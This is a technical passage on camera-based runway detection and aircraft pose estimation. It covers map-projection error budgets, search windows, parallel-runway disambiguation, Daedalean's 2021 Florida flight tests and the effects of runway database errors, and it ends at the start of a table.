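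A simulator is good for testing the whole calculation because the true pose is known. Zhu and colleagues' simulator can also shift the stored runway without moving the rendered one, which creates a map error of known size. If a designer shifts the stored runway 5 m sideways, the prediction at 5 km should move by 7 pixels.

### The example runway at 5 km

At 5 km from the threshold, the aircraft in the running example is 5.3 km from its aiming point and 278 m above the runway. Suppose it is on the extended centreline, its camera is level and points straight along the runway, and the optical centre is at column 2,000 and row 1,500. On a flat Earth, the runway corners would appear as follows.

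| Runway edge | Distance | Left corner | Right corner | Row | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 5 km | Column 1,963 | Column 2,037 | 1,908 | 74 pixels |
| Far | 8 km | Column 1,977 | Column 2,023 | 1,755 | 46 pixels |

The runway is about 153 pixels tall in the image, although it is 60 times as long as it is wide. If the camera were tilted 7° down on an aircraft flying 3° nose-up, the near edge would appear 105 pixels above the centre of the image instead of 408 below it, but the runway would still be about 153 pixels tall.

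The Earth's surface drops below a level line by roughly the distance squared divided by twice the Earth's radius. The drop is 2 m at 5 km and 5 m at 8 km, which lowers the near edge by 3 pixels in the image and the far edge by 5. The conversion through x, y and z already includes this curvature, so only software that uses a flat local grid instead has to correct for it.

Slope has a larger effect. If the runway climbs at 1%, its far end is 30 m higher than its near end and appears 28 pixels further up the image. With curvature included, the runway is then about 179 pixels tall. The software therefore needs the elevations of both ends. The touchdown-zone slope in Navigraph's database is not enough, because it covers only the first third of the runway.

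### How far off the prediction can be

A sideways position error of s metres at a distance of d metres moves the prediction by

f × s ÷ d pixels

and an angular error of α moves it by

f × tan α pixels

For the example at 5 km, a 10 m error in the aircraft's sideways position moves the prediction by 15 pixels. An error of 0.5° in heading moves it by 64 pixels, and a 5 m sideways error in the map by 7. If each figure is one standard deviation and the errors are independent, they combine as

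√(15² + 64² + 7²) ≈ 66 pixels

The effect of a heading error does not depend on distance, but the effects of the other two errors do, so the relative sizes of the three effects change during the approach. All figures below are in pixels except the distance.

| Distance to threshold | Position, 10 m | Heading, 0.5° | Map, 5 m | Combined | Three times combined | Width of near edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
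| 5 km | 15 | 64 | 7 | 66 | 199 | 74 |
| 2 km | 37 | 64 | 18 | 76 | 229 | 184 |
| 1 km | 74 | 64 | 37 | 104 | 313 | 368 |
| 0.5 km | 147 | 64 | 74 | 176 | 529 | 735 |

Heading error is the largest error until about 1.1 km from the threshold, where the 10 m position error exceeds it. Within about 570 m of the threshold, the map error alone is larger than the heading error. Better coordinates would therefore improve the prediction mainly near the runway.

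The distance at which position error overtakes heading error depends on sensor quality. If the inertial system kept heading error to 0.1°, that error would contribute only 13 pixels, and position error would already be larger at 5 km. The combined error at that distance would fall from 66 to 21 pixels. A designer with a low-cost heading sensor would gain more from improving it than from buying a more accurate map.

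In *Optical Navigation Sensor for Runway Relative Positioning of Aircraft during Final Approach*, Hiba, Gáti and Manecy (2021) present a detector that finds the threshold markings without input from an inertial sensor, which they say most robust runway detectors require. Errors in measured heading do not affect such a detector, but it also works without the help of a predicted runway position.

Pitch error affects the runway's predicted vertical position in the same way that heading error affects its horizontal position. Inertial systems usually measure pitch more accurately than heading because gravity provides a reference. With errors of 0.1° in pitch and 10 m in height, the vertical error at 5 km is about 20 pixels. An error of 10 m in distance along the approach adds less than one pixel.

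These sums treat each error separately. Zhang and colleagues use a more general method, which calculates how much each pixel coordinate changes for a small change in latitude, longitude, height, yaw, pitch or roll. If J is the row of those six rates of change for one pixel coordinate, and P is the table of variances and covariances from the navigation system, then

variance of the pixel coordinate = J P Jᵀ

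Unlike the root sum of squares, this formula accounts for correlated errors. It also includes the effect of roll, which rotates the image about its centre and so moves a runway near the edge more than one in the middle. The map's variance still has to be added.

### Sizing the search window

At 5 km, three standard deviations are 199 pixels horizontally, so the search window should allow about 200 pixels on each side of the predicted centreline. It must also fit the runway, whose near edge extends 37 pixels either side of the centre, so the full width is about 474 pixels. Vertically, three standard deviations add 59 pixels above and below the runway, which is 153 pixels tall, for a height of about 270 pixels. The window covers just over 1% of the image.

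Zhang and colleagues set their margins at two standard deviations. They found that too small a margin cuts off the runway's edges and too large a margin includes many more misleading lines. Their search region took up less than 25% of the image in tests at heights of 200 ft and below, where the runway fills much more of the image than it does from higher up.

If the errors are normally distributed, the sideways error exceeds two standard deviations about once in 22 cases and three about once in 370. Heading error tends to last for much of an approach, so each case is closer to a whole approach than to a single frame, and a runway outside the window in one image will probably be outside it in the next. Even a window extending three standard deviations to each side is therefore not enough unless the system can also recover when it finds nothing. Whether it can recover depends on how it uses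 the window ("Using the prediction to narrow the search and pick the right runway").

The 30 m height mistake is a constant offset that affects every approach to that runway, so it does not belong in the root sum of squares. It would put the predicted near edge 44 pixels too high, using up most of the 59-pixel margin below it. The actual near edge would then fall outside the margin on about 23% of approaches, compared with about 0.3% without the mistake. Enlarging the window to cover such mistakes would hide them, so the designer should correct the height reference instead.

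### When terrain hides the runway

The projection gives a pixel position for each corner even if there is a mountain in the way. To find out whether the aircraft can see a corner, the software follows the straight line from the camera to that corner and compares its height with the terrain model. Let A be the aircraft's height above the corner, E the corner's elevation, and T the terrain height at a distance x before the corner. If the aircraft is at a distance d, the corner is visible when, at every point along the line,

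T + x (d − x) ÷ (2 × Earth's radius) < E + A x ÷ d

The term with the Earth's radius accounts for curvature. It never exceeds half a metre when the aircraft is 5 km away, but reaches nearly 8 m at 20 km.

On the example's straight approach, a hill 2 km before the threshold would have to rise to within about 10 m of the flight path to hide the threshold. The check is more useful while the aircraft is turning towards the runway, because a ridge that the flight path goes around can then block the view.

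Suppose the aircraft is 5 km from the threshold and 278 m above it during such a turn, and a ridge on the line of sight, 2 km before the threshold, rises 130 m above the runway. The ridge hides the threshold and about 640 m of ground beyond it, but the far end of the runway may still be visible. The system should therefore test several points along the runway. If it tests only the threshold, it might predict that the whole runway is visible or that none of it is, when only the far part appears in the image.

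Graphics hardware can do the same test by drawing the terrain and discarding anything hidden behind something nearer. *Semantics from Space* (2024) does this to project stored land-cover maps into images from an aerial camera. It also spaces its map points more widely farther from the camera to save memory and time. That suits land cover because distant ground takes up few pixels, but it could miss a narrow ridge near the runway. A landing system should therefore keep its terrain model at full detail near the runway.

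Coarse grids tend to underestimate sharp ridges because their points rarely fall exactly on the crest. If both sides of a ridge slope at 30° and the grid has a point every 30 m, the nearest point can be 15 m from the crest and almost 9 m below it. With points 90 m apart, the shortfall can reach 26 m. Either error may lead the software to predict a clear view when the ridge hides the runway. Trees add to the error if the terrain model includes only bare ground.

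Terrain models can also disagree, as Bougacha and colleagues found when elevation models and ground heights differed between the providers of their synthetic images. Some camera positions that should have been in the air ended up inside a hillside or below the ground, and some runways rose and fell strongly every few tens of metres. Because of these and other faults, they discarded images and kept about 110,000 of the roughly 150,000 they had planned. They give no separate count for terrain, and their sources were virtual globes and flight simulators, so the figures don't measure the quality of certified aviation data. The faults still show why a designer should check a terrain model against the surveyed runway elevations before relying on it.

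The height references have to match here too. SRTM and Copernicus give heights above sea level, so comparing them directly with a GNSS height would repeat the geoid mistake. Even with matching references, the software should declare a corner visible or hidden only when the line of sight clears the terrain, or falls below it, by more than the combined error of the terrain model and the aircraft's height. Between those limits the corner could be either visible or hidden, so if the detector finds no runway, that is only weak evidence that it has failed.

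## Using the prediction to narrow the search and pick the right runway

For each image, the projection gives a runway outline and an estimate of how far off it might be. At 5 km in the running example, the near edge of the outline is 74 pixels wide, the standard error is 66 pixels sideways and about 20 vertically, and the search window is 474 × 270 pixels. A designer can crop the image to that window before detection, search the whole image and reject detections outside the window, favour detections close to the prediction, or feed the outline to the network as an extra input. These designs differ most in how they fail when the prediction is wrong.

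### Cropping to the search window

The software crops the window from the image, runs the detector only on the crop, and adds the window's position to the result to get full-image coordinates.

Cropping the image to the search window preserves detail and saves time. Detection networks usually accept images of a modest, fixed size. If the software shrank the example camera's image from 4,000 pixels across to 1,000, the near edge of the runway would be 18 pixels wide and the far edge less than 12. The search window is small enough to fit into the same network at full resolution.

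*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes taking 224 × 224 pixel crops from images of about 3000 × 2000, because processing whole images would be too demanding. The software halved the resolution until the runway could fit in a crop, then tried random crops until one contained the entire runway. That works for training, where labels give the runway's position, but in flight a detector or a map prior has to place the crop. In the example, a full-resolution crop centred on the prediction would leave 75 pixels on each side of the runway's near edge, so heading and position errors would cut part of it off on about one approach in four. Halving the resolution first would reduce that to about one in 200.

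If the prediction is wrong and the search window misses the runway, the detector may find nothing, or it may mistake a road in the window for the runway. If the window's border cuts through the runway, the detector may report a runway that is too short or too narrow. A window with no detection is also ambiguous, because fog or a detector failure would produce the same result as a bad prediction.

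The system therefore needs a way to search the whole image after several windows with no detection. A full search can't use the prior to exclude lookalikes, and it starts just when the prior is in doubt. The system should use the resulting detections to find out what went wrong before using them for guidance.

A better arrangement is to keep running the full search, but less often than the narrowed one. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system whose camera took six 12-megapixel images per second. The test aircraft's computer could run the full-image detector only once every 1.4 seconds. Between runs, the software extrapolated the runway's position from the image's rotation, and during sharp turns it lost the runway for a few seconds. A detector working on 1% of the image could probably have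 run on every frame while the full search continued in the background.

### Rejecting detections outside the window

In the second design, often called gating, the detector searches the whole image without help from the map. The software then measures how far each detection lies from the prediction, in units of the expected error:

d² = (sideways offset ÷ 66)² + (vertical offset ÷ 20)²

The system rejects any detection for which d² exceeds a chosen limit L. If the errors are normally distributed and independent, a correct detection exceeds the limit with probability e^(−L/2), so a limit of 9.2 rejects 1% of correct detections. A taxiway 200 m to one side of the runway appears 294 pixels from the runway when seen from 5 km and has a d² of about 20, so the system rejects it.

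Gating saves no computing time, but it keeps detections that cropping would lose. If the prior is wrong, the software rejects the real runway but still records a confident detection at the same offset in image after image. That pattern points to an error in the heading, the position or the map, which an empty crop would not reveal.

Balduzzi and colleagues' software applies a similar test using earlier images instead of a map. It predicts where the runway it is following should appear next, and accepts a new detection as the same runway only if it is close enough to that prediction. Heading error changes slowly, so it largely cancels from one image to the next, and the limit can be much tighter than 66 pixels. However, if the software starts by following the wrong strip, it will keep following it.

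Gating works well against random false detections. Suppose each image has a probability p of containing a false detection, and the software starts following an object only after n detections in a row within a fraction A of the image. Balduzzi and colleagues put the chance that random false detections meet this condition at no more than (A p)ⁿ, which is one in 10¹⁵ when p = 0.1, A = 0.01 and n = 5. But the formula assumes that false detections fall anywhere in the image, independently of one another. A road that resembles a runway violates this assumption because it does so in every image and stays in the same place. All the false detections in their flight tests were of real objects. They attribute these detections mostly to too little training data and to settings chosen to avoid missing runways.

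### Weighting detections by distance

A hard limit treats a detection just inside it as fully acceptable and one just outside as worthless. Weighting removes the step by multiplying the network's confidence by a factor that falls with distance:

score = confidence × e^(−d²/2)

Suppose the detector finds the runway exactly where the map predicts it, with a confidence of 0.6, and a service road 147 pixels to the right, with a confidence of 0.9. The runway scores 0.60 and the road 0.08, so the software picks the runway despite the detector's higher confidence in the road.

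If a heading error of about 0.8° moves the prediction 100 pixels to the right, the runway scores 0.19 and the road 0.70. Nothing in the result shows that the prior has failed, because one candidate always has the highest score. The system should therefore require a minimum score and a clear lead over the runner-up.

The factor falls so quickly away from the prediction that no confidence could make up for it. At 400 pixels, it is about one in 80 million. A designer can limit this by adding a small constant, such as 0.01, for the chance that the prior is wrong. A clear, isolated runway in an unexpected place then keeps a low but usable score. The scores still only rank the candidates, because a network's confidence is not a probability unless someone has calibrated it against real errors.

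### Feeding the map to the network

In the fourth design, the software adds the predicted outline to the image as an extra layer, alongside red, green and blue, and the network learns during training how to weight and combine the layers. It can learn relationships that a formula misses, such as relying more on the outline in haze.

Research on self-driving cars shows that a wrong map can be worse than no map. *NavMapFusion* (Monninger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to draw the lane lines, road edges and pedestrian crossings around a car, using images from six cameras and road lines from OpenStreetMap. Mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100, measured how well the network found true lines without adding false ones. A similar network without a map scored 22.4. The network with a map scored 26.6 when the map was correct, but 17.8 when it showed a different road location.

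When Monninger and colleagues supplied a wrong-place map in 10% of training cases, the network scored 24.7 with the correct map and 24.0 with the wrong one. Wrong maps now did much less harm, but the network had lost nearly half of the benefit of a correct map. The wrong map's gain over 22.4 presumably comes from the altered training or from features that most streets share, since a map of another street contains nothing specific to this one.

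The benefit also grew with distance. The map made no difference in an area 60 m long around the car, but it raised the score by 57% in one 150 m long. The map helped most where the cameras provided the least information, which is also where a wrong map is hardest to detect from the image. In runway detection, this happens at long range and in poor visibility.

*Uni-PrevPredMap* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a network performs when its map is missing. A network that always had a map in training scored 82.9 with one and 16.6 without. A second network trained with no prior information 50% of the time, with only its own earlier predictions 30% of the time, and with those predictions plus a deliberately distorted map 20% of the time. It scored 80.9 with a distorted map and 74.0 without a map, so it scored two points lower than the first network when both had maps but could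 still work without one.

Peng and colleagues' other tests more closely resemble the errors in a runway prediction. With a perfect map, the network scored 85.6. Moving individual lines by up to 6 m reduced the score to 80.9, but moving the whole map by up to 3 m reduced it to 77.0, which removed most of the gain from using a map. A heading or position error shifts the whole predicted runway, so it resembles the more damaging case. They also supplied mirror-image maps and show examples in which the network still followed the real road, but they give no score for that test. They note that no public dataset pairs camera images with maps that are actually out of date.

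A runway detector is especially prone to this problem because researchers label its training images with the same projection. If the software draws the map layer from the same corners and camera pose as the label, the extra input is identical to the correct answer. The network can then get a perfect training score by copying the outline without using the image. In flight, it would report a runway wherever the map predicted one, even when cloud blocked the view.

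Training should therefore shift the map layer by realistic errors, leave it blank in some images, and sometimes place it where there is no runway, while keeping the labels on the true runway. To check whether this has worked, an engineer can move the map layer by 100 pixels, leave the image unchanged, and measure how far the detection moves. The detection will stay in place if the network is locating the runway from the image, and will move 100 pixels if it is copying the map.

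Copied corners would also pass both later cross-checks, the comparison with the map and the residual test. A designer who plans to use these checks should keep map data out of the detector or run a second detector without it.

### Choosing between parallel runways

A detector finds runways but does not name them, so the database has to supply the names. Bougacha and colleagues, for example, label every runway whose approach cone contains the aircraft. The cone extends 3° to either side of the runway's centreline, or 262 m at 5 km from the threshold. At that distance, an aircraft lined up with one runway is also inside the cone of a parallel runway 230 m away, and a detector trained on those labels should report both.

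Suppose the detector finds one runway exactly where the map predicts the intended one. The parallel runway's predicted position is D pixels away, and the prediction's standard error is σ. If the two runways were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the detection is the intended one are

odds = e^(D² ÷ 2σ²)

At 5 km, a separation of 230 m gives a D of 338 pixels and odds of about 450,000 to 1. A separation of 100 m gives a D of 147 pixels and odds of only 12 to 1. These best-case figures assume that the detection falls exactly on the prediction, which will seldom happen. If the detection is off by 66 pixels towards the other runway, the odds drop to about 2,800 to 1 at 230 m and 1.3 to 1 at 100 m.

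A more practical measure is how often the software would mislabel the intended runway if it detected only that runway and matched it to the nearest prediction. This happens when the error toward the other runway exceeds half of D. The table also gives the best-case odds if one approach in 1,000 has a fault that could put the prediction anywhere across the image.

| Separation | D at 5 km | Best-case odds | Best-case odds with rare faults | Wrong name, normal errors only |
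|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 147 pixels | 12 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 13% of approaches |
| 150 m | 221 pixels | 260 to 1 | 250 to 1 | 5% |
| 230 m | 338 pixels | 450,000 to 1 | 23,000 to 1 | 0.5% |

The figure of 450,000 is untrustworthy because it depends on the far tail of the normal distribution. An offset of 338 pixels is 5.1 standard errors, and under a normal distribution an error at least that large in one direction has a probability of about one in six million. Nobody will fly enough approaches to confirm that probability. Real errors of this size usually come from mistakes and faults, such as using ground track instead of heading, which the 66-pixel standard error does not include.

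The figure is also very sensitive to σ. Rounding 66.2 pixels to 66 raises it to about 500,000, and a heading error of 1° instead of 0.5° lowers it to 30. The ratio of 12 to 1 for the closer runways is more believable because it depends on errors about two standard errors in size, which an ordinary test programme can measure.

Adding images from the same distance helps little, since the heading error is nearly the same in all of them. Waiting until the aircraft is closer helps more. At 2 km, runways 100 m apart are 368 pixels apart in the image, and the best-case odds rise from 12 to 1 to about 110,000 to 1, although the same doubts about the tail apply. But at 70 m/s, the aircraft would then reach the threshold in less than half a minute.

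If both runways are visible, the software can match both detections to the predictions at the same time. A heading error shifts both predictions by almost the same amount, so the left-hand detection is still the left-hand runway even if both detections are 200 pixels from their predictions. A sideways position error also shifts the predictions together if the runway thresholds are level with each other. Matching each detection separately ignores this shared shift and could assign both detections to the same runway.

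The spacing between the runways in the image provides a further test. Runways 230 m apart should appear 338 pixels apart, and independent 5 m errors in their surveyed positions would change that by only about 10 pixels. If the detector instead finds the left-hand runway and a taxiway 200 m further left, they will be 294 pixels apart. That is more than four standard errors from the expected spacing, so the software can rule out that pair as the two runways.

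Joint matching needs both runways in the image. If snow covers one, or the detector misses it, the choice again depends on heading. The same problem occurs with three evenly spaced runways when the detector finds only two, because they could be the left and centre runways or the centre and right ones.

### The Florida flight tests

The Swiss company Daedalean tested its landing system with the FAA on Florida's Atlantic coast on 31 March 2021. Balduzzi and colleagues, who developed the system, report the results. A Cessna 182 carried the camera under its right wing, and FAA staff watched the output on board. The system was meant to guide the aircraft from about 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) to 0.3 nautical miles (0.6 km) from the runway.

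The executive summary lists two flights and eighteen approaches. On the first flight, in clear daylight, the aircraft made four approaches to Sebastian and four to runway 12L at Vero Beach. On the second, which began before sunset, it made three approaches to Vero Beach's parallel runway, 12R, and seven to Sebastian. Each flight ended with a landing at Melbourne. The network was trained on images from Sebastian and Melbourne but none from Vero Beach.

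The system had a database of runway names, end positions, widths and slopes, but did not use it to predict where to look. GPS only helped choose the runway before the landing began, and the designers left the choice between parallel runways to the pilot or another system. They compared the guidance with recorded GPS data, which they assigned an uncertainty of 10 m.

According to the main text, the system performed well on two of the four approaches to runway 12L and all three to 12R despite sun glare, apart from an error caused by the stored runway width (see "Computing the aircraft's position from surveyed runway dimensions"). Seven approaches at one unfamiliar airport are too few to estimate a failure rate.

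On the other two approaches to 12L, the detector found several runways, including a parallel one that came into view first, and the system never began following the intended runway. According to the main text, the system detected that its uncertainty was high and gave no guidance. The report's appendix, which numbers the approaches differently, lists one approach on the first flight where the system failed in this way and withheld guidance. It also lists two on the second flight where the system followed something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. The accounts do not fully agree, so the tests can't support the claim that the system always withheld guidance when it was following the wrong object.

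The most striking false detection came between airports, when the system briefly followed a river crossed by two bridges that resembled the ends of a runway.

A map prior would almost certainly have prevented the river detection, as long as no real runway was in view nearby. The projection would have placed no runway in that part of the image, even with a position error of hundreds of metres. Balduzzi and colleagues describe such a check, which uses a rough position and the runway database to work out whether a runway could be in view. They had switched off the component that included it for the flights because it was not ready.

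The parallel runway is a harder case because it was a real runway in the database, so a simple check that a detection matches some runway would have accepted it. A prior that predicted both runways could have been used to identify the one that appeared first, though how reliably would have depended on their separation and the heading error. Once both were visible, the prior could have been matched to the pair. Balduzzi and colleagues propose showing pilots all the detections and asking for confirmation. Their safety analysis relies on the crew noticing when a small picture of the detected object does not match the real runway. That should work if the object is a river, but a small picture of 12R could look much like one of 12L.

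A better prediction of where to look would not have solved the problems after sunset, because directing the detector to the right pixels doesn't increase their contrast. The FAA pilots reported that they could see the runway in evening conditions when the system did not detect it. At the final landing in Melbourne, in light well below its design limits, the system did not detect the runway at all.

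### Identifying a runway from its surroundings

A map prior identifies a runway by its position, so a wrong position can lead to the wrong runway. In *Machine Vision for Airport Runway Identification*, NASA researchers Schubert, Moore and colleagues tried to identify runways by appearance instead, without using navigation data. They cite as motivation more than 500 incidents involving an incorrect runway since 1999, including a Boeing 747 that landed at the wrong airport in Kansas.

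*Machine Vision Identification of Airport Runways With Visible and Infrared Videos* (Moore, Schubert and colleagues, 2016) describes a collection of 19 videos of approaches to nine runways, filmed by day and night in clear air, rain and fog. The researchers chose two to eight points along each approach and cut up to four reference pictures from the frame at each point, showing the runway, the land on either side, and the whole scene. Of the resulting 321 pictures, 289 were clear enough to use without enhancement.

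For each video frame, the software used a standard method called SURF to find small distinctive patterns, then looked for them in every reference picture. It kept a match only if it worked in both directions and was clearly better than the next best. It then tested whether a plausible change of viewpoint could map the reference picture onto the frame, and discarded matches that would require the scene to flip or twist.

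The last step turned the matches into a probability for each point on each approach. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the probabilities that each matched picture indicates a particular point, the combined probability is

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…

Three matches with a probability of 0.6 each combine to give 0.94. Under this formula, a match can only raise the probability, and two different places could both exceed 90%, so the result is better treated as a score.

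The method identified the correct runway in most frames where it found a usable match, often with a probability above 90%. At Frankfurt it did so in nearly every frame. It wrongly matched a few frames from Fairmont, West Virginia, to Las Vegas. In fog it more often returned no answer, and Schubert and colleagues report a strong identification in only 20% of frames in one foggy video.

The reference pictures included frames from the same video that the software had to identify, which made this test easier. An aircraft would have to rely on pictures from an earlier flight. Moore and colleagues could test that for only four runways, and the results were much weaker. Two clear daytime videos of the same runway at Hampton, Virginia, matched each other well, but neither matched a foggy one. Matches between separate recordings generally required the same time of day, the same type of camera and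 good visibility, although ordinary and short-wave infrared videos matched strongly in one daytime case. Moore and colleagues call these conclusions tentative because they had few repeated flights.

The software processed about ten frames per second on a computer with 16 processors and four graphics cards, and processing time grows in proportion to the number of stored pictures. Schubert and colleagues expected a working database to need pictures from different times of day and seasons, taken with the same type of camera and recent enough to show major new roads and buildings. They concluded that the method could not be the only backup to other navigation because of poor weather. It could still catch an error that a map prior would miss, such as a false GPS position that makes the wrong airport look like the right one.

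## Computing the aircraft's position from surveyed runway dimensions

Once the system has identified the runway, it can compute the aircraft's position from the detected outline. The outline gives angles and proportions but no distances, so at least one length must come from another source, usually the database. Some designs take only the runway's width and slope from the database, while others use the coordinates of every corner. The choice affects how database errors change the computed position.

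### Why one image has no scale

The projection divides each point's sideways and vertical offsets by its distance ahead of the camera, so scaling the whole scene up or down leaves the image unchanged. For example, a runway 32 m wide seen from 2,000 m away and 121 m up has the same outline as a proportionately shorter runway 30 m wide seen from 1,875 m away and 113 m up. Improving the camera or the network would not make it possible to distinguish the two from the outline alone.

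Any one known length, such as the aircraft's height from an altimeter or the distance flown between two images, is enough to set the scale of the position estimate. Runway width is convenient because databases list it and the near edge faces the camera almost squarely. Runway length is less useful on its own because the camera sees the runway at a shallow angle, and its apparent length also depends on the aircraft's height.

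### Using only width and slope

The Daedalean system that Balduzzi and colleagues describe takes the runway's width and slope from its database. It uses the stored runway coordinates only to identify the runway.

Once the detector has found the runway, the system enlarges the box around it to three times its size and shrinks the result to 128 × 128 pixels. Four networks of the same design, which started training from different random values, then examine this crop. Each estimates six parameters:

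- the column and row of the vanishing point, where the runway's sides would meet if extended
- three angles that describe how the runway is tilted in the image and how its sides spread
- the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the threshold

Each network also estimates the uncertainty of these values. The system averages the four sets and treats disagreement between the networks as further uncertainty. Ordinary software then calculates the pose from the six parameters and the stored width, and a filter smooths the result over time.

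For a level camera pointing along a flat runway, the calculation reduces to two formulas. Let a and b be the angles that the left and right sides make with a vertical line through the vanishing point. Then

height = width ÷ (tan a + tan b)

distance = f × height ÷ (rows from vanishing point to threshold)

For the 32 m runway seen from 2,000 m, both angles are 7.6° and the threshold is 443 rows below the vanishing point. The formulas give a height of 121 m and a distance of 2,000 m. The first formula does not include the threshold, which is consistent with Balduzzi and colleagues' finding that computed altitude does not depend on the threshold parameter.

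They give two reasons for not relying on the four corners alone. Trees or weather can hide a corner even before it leaves the camera's view. Small errors in the corner positions can also greatly change the angle between the runway's sides, and therefore the computed height.

Estimating the angle directly does not remove that sensitivity. After the developers excluded one runway with biased results, errors in the three angles on validation images had standard deviations of about 0.5° to 0.65°. In the example above, an error of 0.6° in the angle between the sides changes the height by about 5 m and the distance by about 80 m. The filter can reduce such errors if they vary from image to image, but it can't reduce an error in the stored width, which is the same in every image.

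The design also uses six image parameters to find six unknowns, so any stored width, even a wrong one, produces a pose that fits the image perfectly.

### Using the coordinates of every corner

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, from Stanford and Airbus, and later work by Bruvik and colleagues use PnP instead. The database supplies a latitude, longitude and elevation for each runway corner. The software looks for the pose that would make those corners appear as close as possible to where the network found them.

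Let uₖ and vₖ be the column and row where the network places corner k. Let Uₖ(pose) and Vₖ(pose) be the column and row that the map projection gives for the same corner from a trial pose. PnP chooses the pose that minimises

Σ [ (uₖ − Uₖ(pose))² ÷ σᵤₖ² + (vₖ − Vₖ(pose))² ÷ σᵥₖ² ]

The sum covers all the corners, and σᵤₖ and σᵥₖ are the network's estimates of its error in each direction. A corner with an expected error of 4 pixels therefore counts one-sixteenth as much as one with an expected error of 1 pixel.

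The solver starts from a rough pose, projects the runway corners into the image, measures how far they are from the detected corners, and adjusts the pose to reduce those distances. It repeats these steps until the improvement is negligible. According to *Predictive Uncertainty*, standard solvers work when the approach angle is at least 1°, but at low altitudes the computed pose becomes sensitive to small pixel errors. The runway then looks flatter, so a one-pixel error is a larger fraction of its apparent height.

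Klushyn and colleagues refine the weighting by also estimating how each corner's horizontal and vertical errors are related. Their system can discard very uncertain corners before computing a position. They found that real corner errors include more outliers than a normal distribution predicts. These outliers strongly influence the fit because it squares the mismatches.

Four corners give eight image coordinates, and a full pose has six unknowns, so two measurements are spare. Bruvik and colleagues also allow for another sensor to supply the aircraft's orientation, which leaves three unknowns and five spare measurements. The spare measurements can reveal a poor fit ("Testing whether the detection fits the surveyed runway").

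In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) tested a simple version, running a corner detector and a standard PnP solver on 1,000 images from LARD 2.0. The median position error was 5.9% of the distance, or about 201 m. When they replaced the detected corners with the labelled ones, the error fell to 2.2%, or about 70 m. Better detection alone would not remove this remaining error. Perfect corners, coordinates and camera data should give almost none, so it must come from the labels, the runway coordinates, the camera model or the solver.

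Daedalean's design gives a position relative to the runway, whereas PnP with surveyed coordinates gives a latitude, longitude and height. If all four stored corners are 5 m too far east, PnP places the aircraft 5 m too far east as well. The shift cancels out in the aircraft's position relative to the stored runway, so guidance based on that position is unaffected, but it would introduce a 5 m discrepancy if the computed latitude and longitude were combined with GNSS data.

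### When the stored width is wrong

In the width-only design, the computed distance follows

computed distance = true distance × (stored width ÷ true width)

As an illustration, suppose the database lists a width of 30 m for a runway that is 32 m wide. At a true distance of 2,000 m, the system computes

2,000 × 30 ÷ 32 = 1,875 m

Height shrinks by the same factor as distance, from 121 m to 113 m on the example approach, so the angle from the threshold up to the aircraft stays at 3.45°.

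The angle to a point a fixed distance past the threshold does change slightly. In the example, the aircraft is descending at 3° towards a point 300 m past the threshold. The computed angle is 2.97° because that 300 m does not shrink with the other distances.

On a 32 m runway, a width error of 1 m, the official tolerance, causes a distance error of about 62 m at 2 km. If the network located every corner to within about 1 pixel, pixel errors would contribute only about 23 m to a PnP distance estimate. Bruvik and colleagues calculate the pose uncertainty from the expected pixel errors, so a designer has to add the uncertainty from the map separately.

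### The Vero Beach approaches

This kind of error occurred in Daedalean's Florida flight tests. On the first approach to runway 12R at Vero Beach, the system slightly underestimated distance and height, while the glide angle stayed within a 0.3° corridor around the GPS data. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute the offset to a "slightly off" runway width in the database. Their appendix describes similar height and distance errors on two approaches to the parallel runway, 12L.

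Their account does not give the faulty width. Their list of test runways gives 12R as 32 m wide, but the FAA's 2026 approach chart, *RNAV (GPS) RWY 12R*, gives 100 ft, or 30.5 m. An airport directory entry reproduced by iFlightPlanner, a flight-planning service, has the same figure. If the database had held 32 m for a runway 30.5 m wide, the system would have overestimated distance by 5%. It underestimated distance, so the stored width must have been smaller than the width the network outlined.

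The database may have held a different, smaller number, or the network may have drawn the edges slightly too far apart, since it wasn't trained on any images from Vero Beach. Either error would reduce the estimated distance and height together and leave the angles nearly unchanged, so the reported pattern alone can't confirm the developers' explanation.

Daedalean's display would not have helped the crew notice a wrong runway width. It draws the detected edges over the camera image, and those lines still lie exactly on the runway when the width in the database is wrong. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a visually correct outline guarantees a correct pose only if the database is correct.

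### Which functions tolerate a scale error

Following the glide path and the centreline depends mainly on angles, so an error of a few percent in the runway width has little effect. An aircraft on the centreline is still computed to be on it, and one 20 m to the right is computed to be 19 m to the right.

Functions that depend on height or distance in metres are more vulnerable. Suppose the crew must decide at a height of 60 m whether to land. With the stored width of 30 m, the system would show 60 m when the aircraft was at 64 m. That error is on the safe side, but a stored width of 34 m would delay the decision until the aircraft was at 56 m.

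The flare, in which the aircraft raises its nose to slow its descent just before touchdown, has less room for error. If it should begin at 10 m, the stored width of 30 m would make it begin at 10.7 m, about 0.2 seconds early, which may be acceptable. A larger error in the other direction is more serious. If the database included the 7.5 m shoulders on each side of a 50 m runway in its width, but the network traced only the runway itself, the system would show 10 m when the aircraft was at 7.7 m. At a descent rate of 3.7 m/s, the aircraft would have 2.1 seconds left before reaching the ground instead of 2.7.

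By then, the threshold is out of the camera's view. With the example camera level, the near edge leaves the image about 100 m before the aircraft reaches it. The sides remain visible, and the first formula still gives height from them and the stored width, but they do not show how far along the runway the aircraft is. Fritsch and colleagues similarly warn that the left side, right side and centreline are not enough to determine a pose. At close range, Shoouri and colleagues switch from runway corners to the painted aiming-point markings, which requires the positions of those markings as well.

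Daedalean intends its system to be used only until well before the flare. Balduzzi and colleagues still list wrong runway dimensions as a possible cause of undetected false guidance, which they classify as catastrophic for a fully autonomous aircraft.

### Wrong length, threshold or slope

The table shows how four map errors affect each design. The example runway is 32 m wide and 2,200 m long from threshold to far end. The aircraft is on the example approach, 2,000 m from the threshold and 121 m above it. The calculations assume perfect detection and give every corner equal weight. The last column also assumes that another sensor supplies the aircraft's exact orientation.

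| Map error | Width-only design | PnP, full pose | PnP, orientation supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
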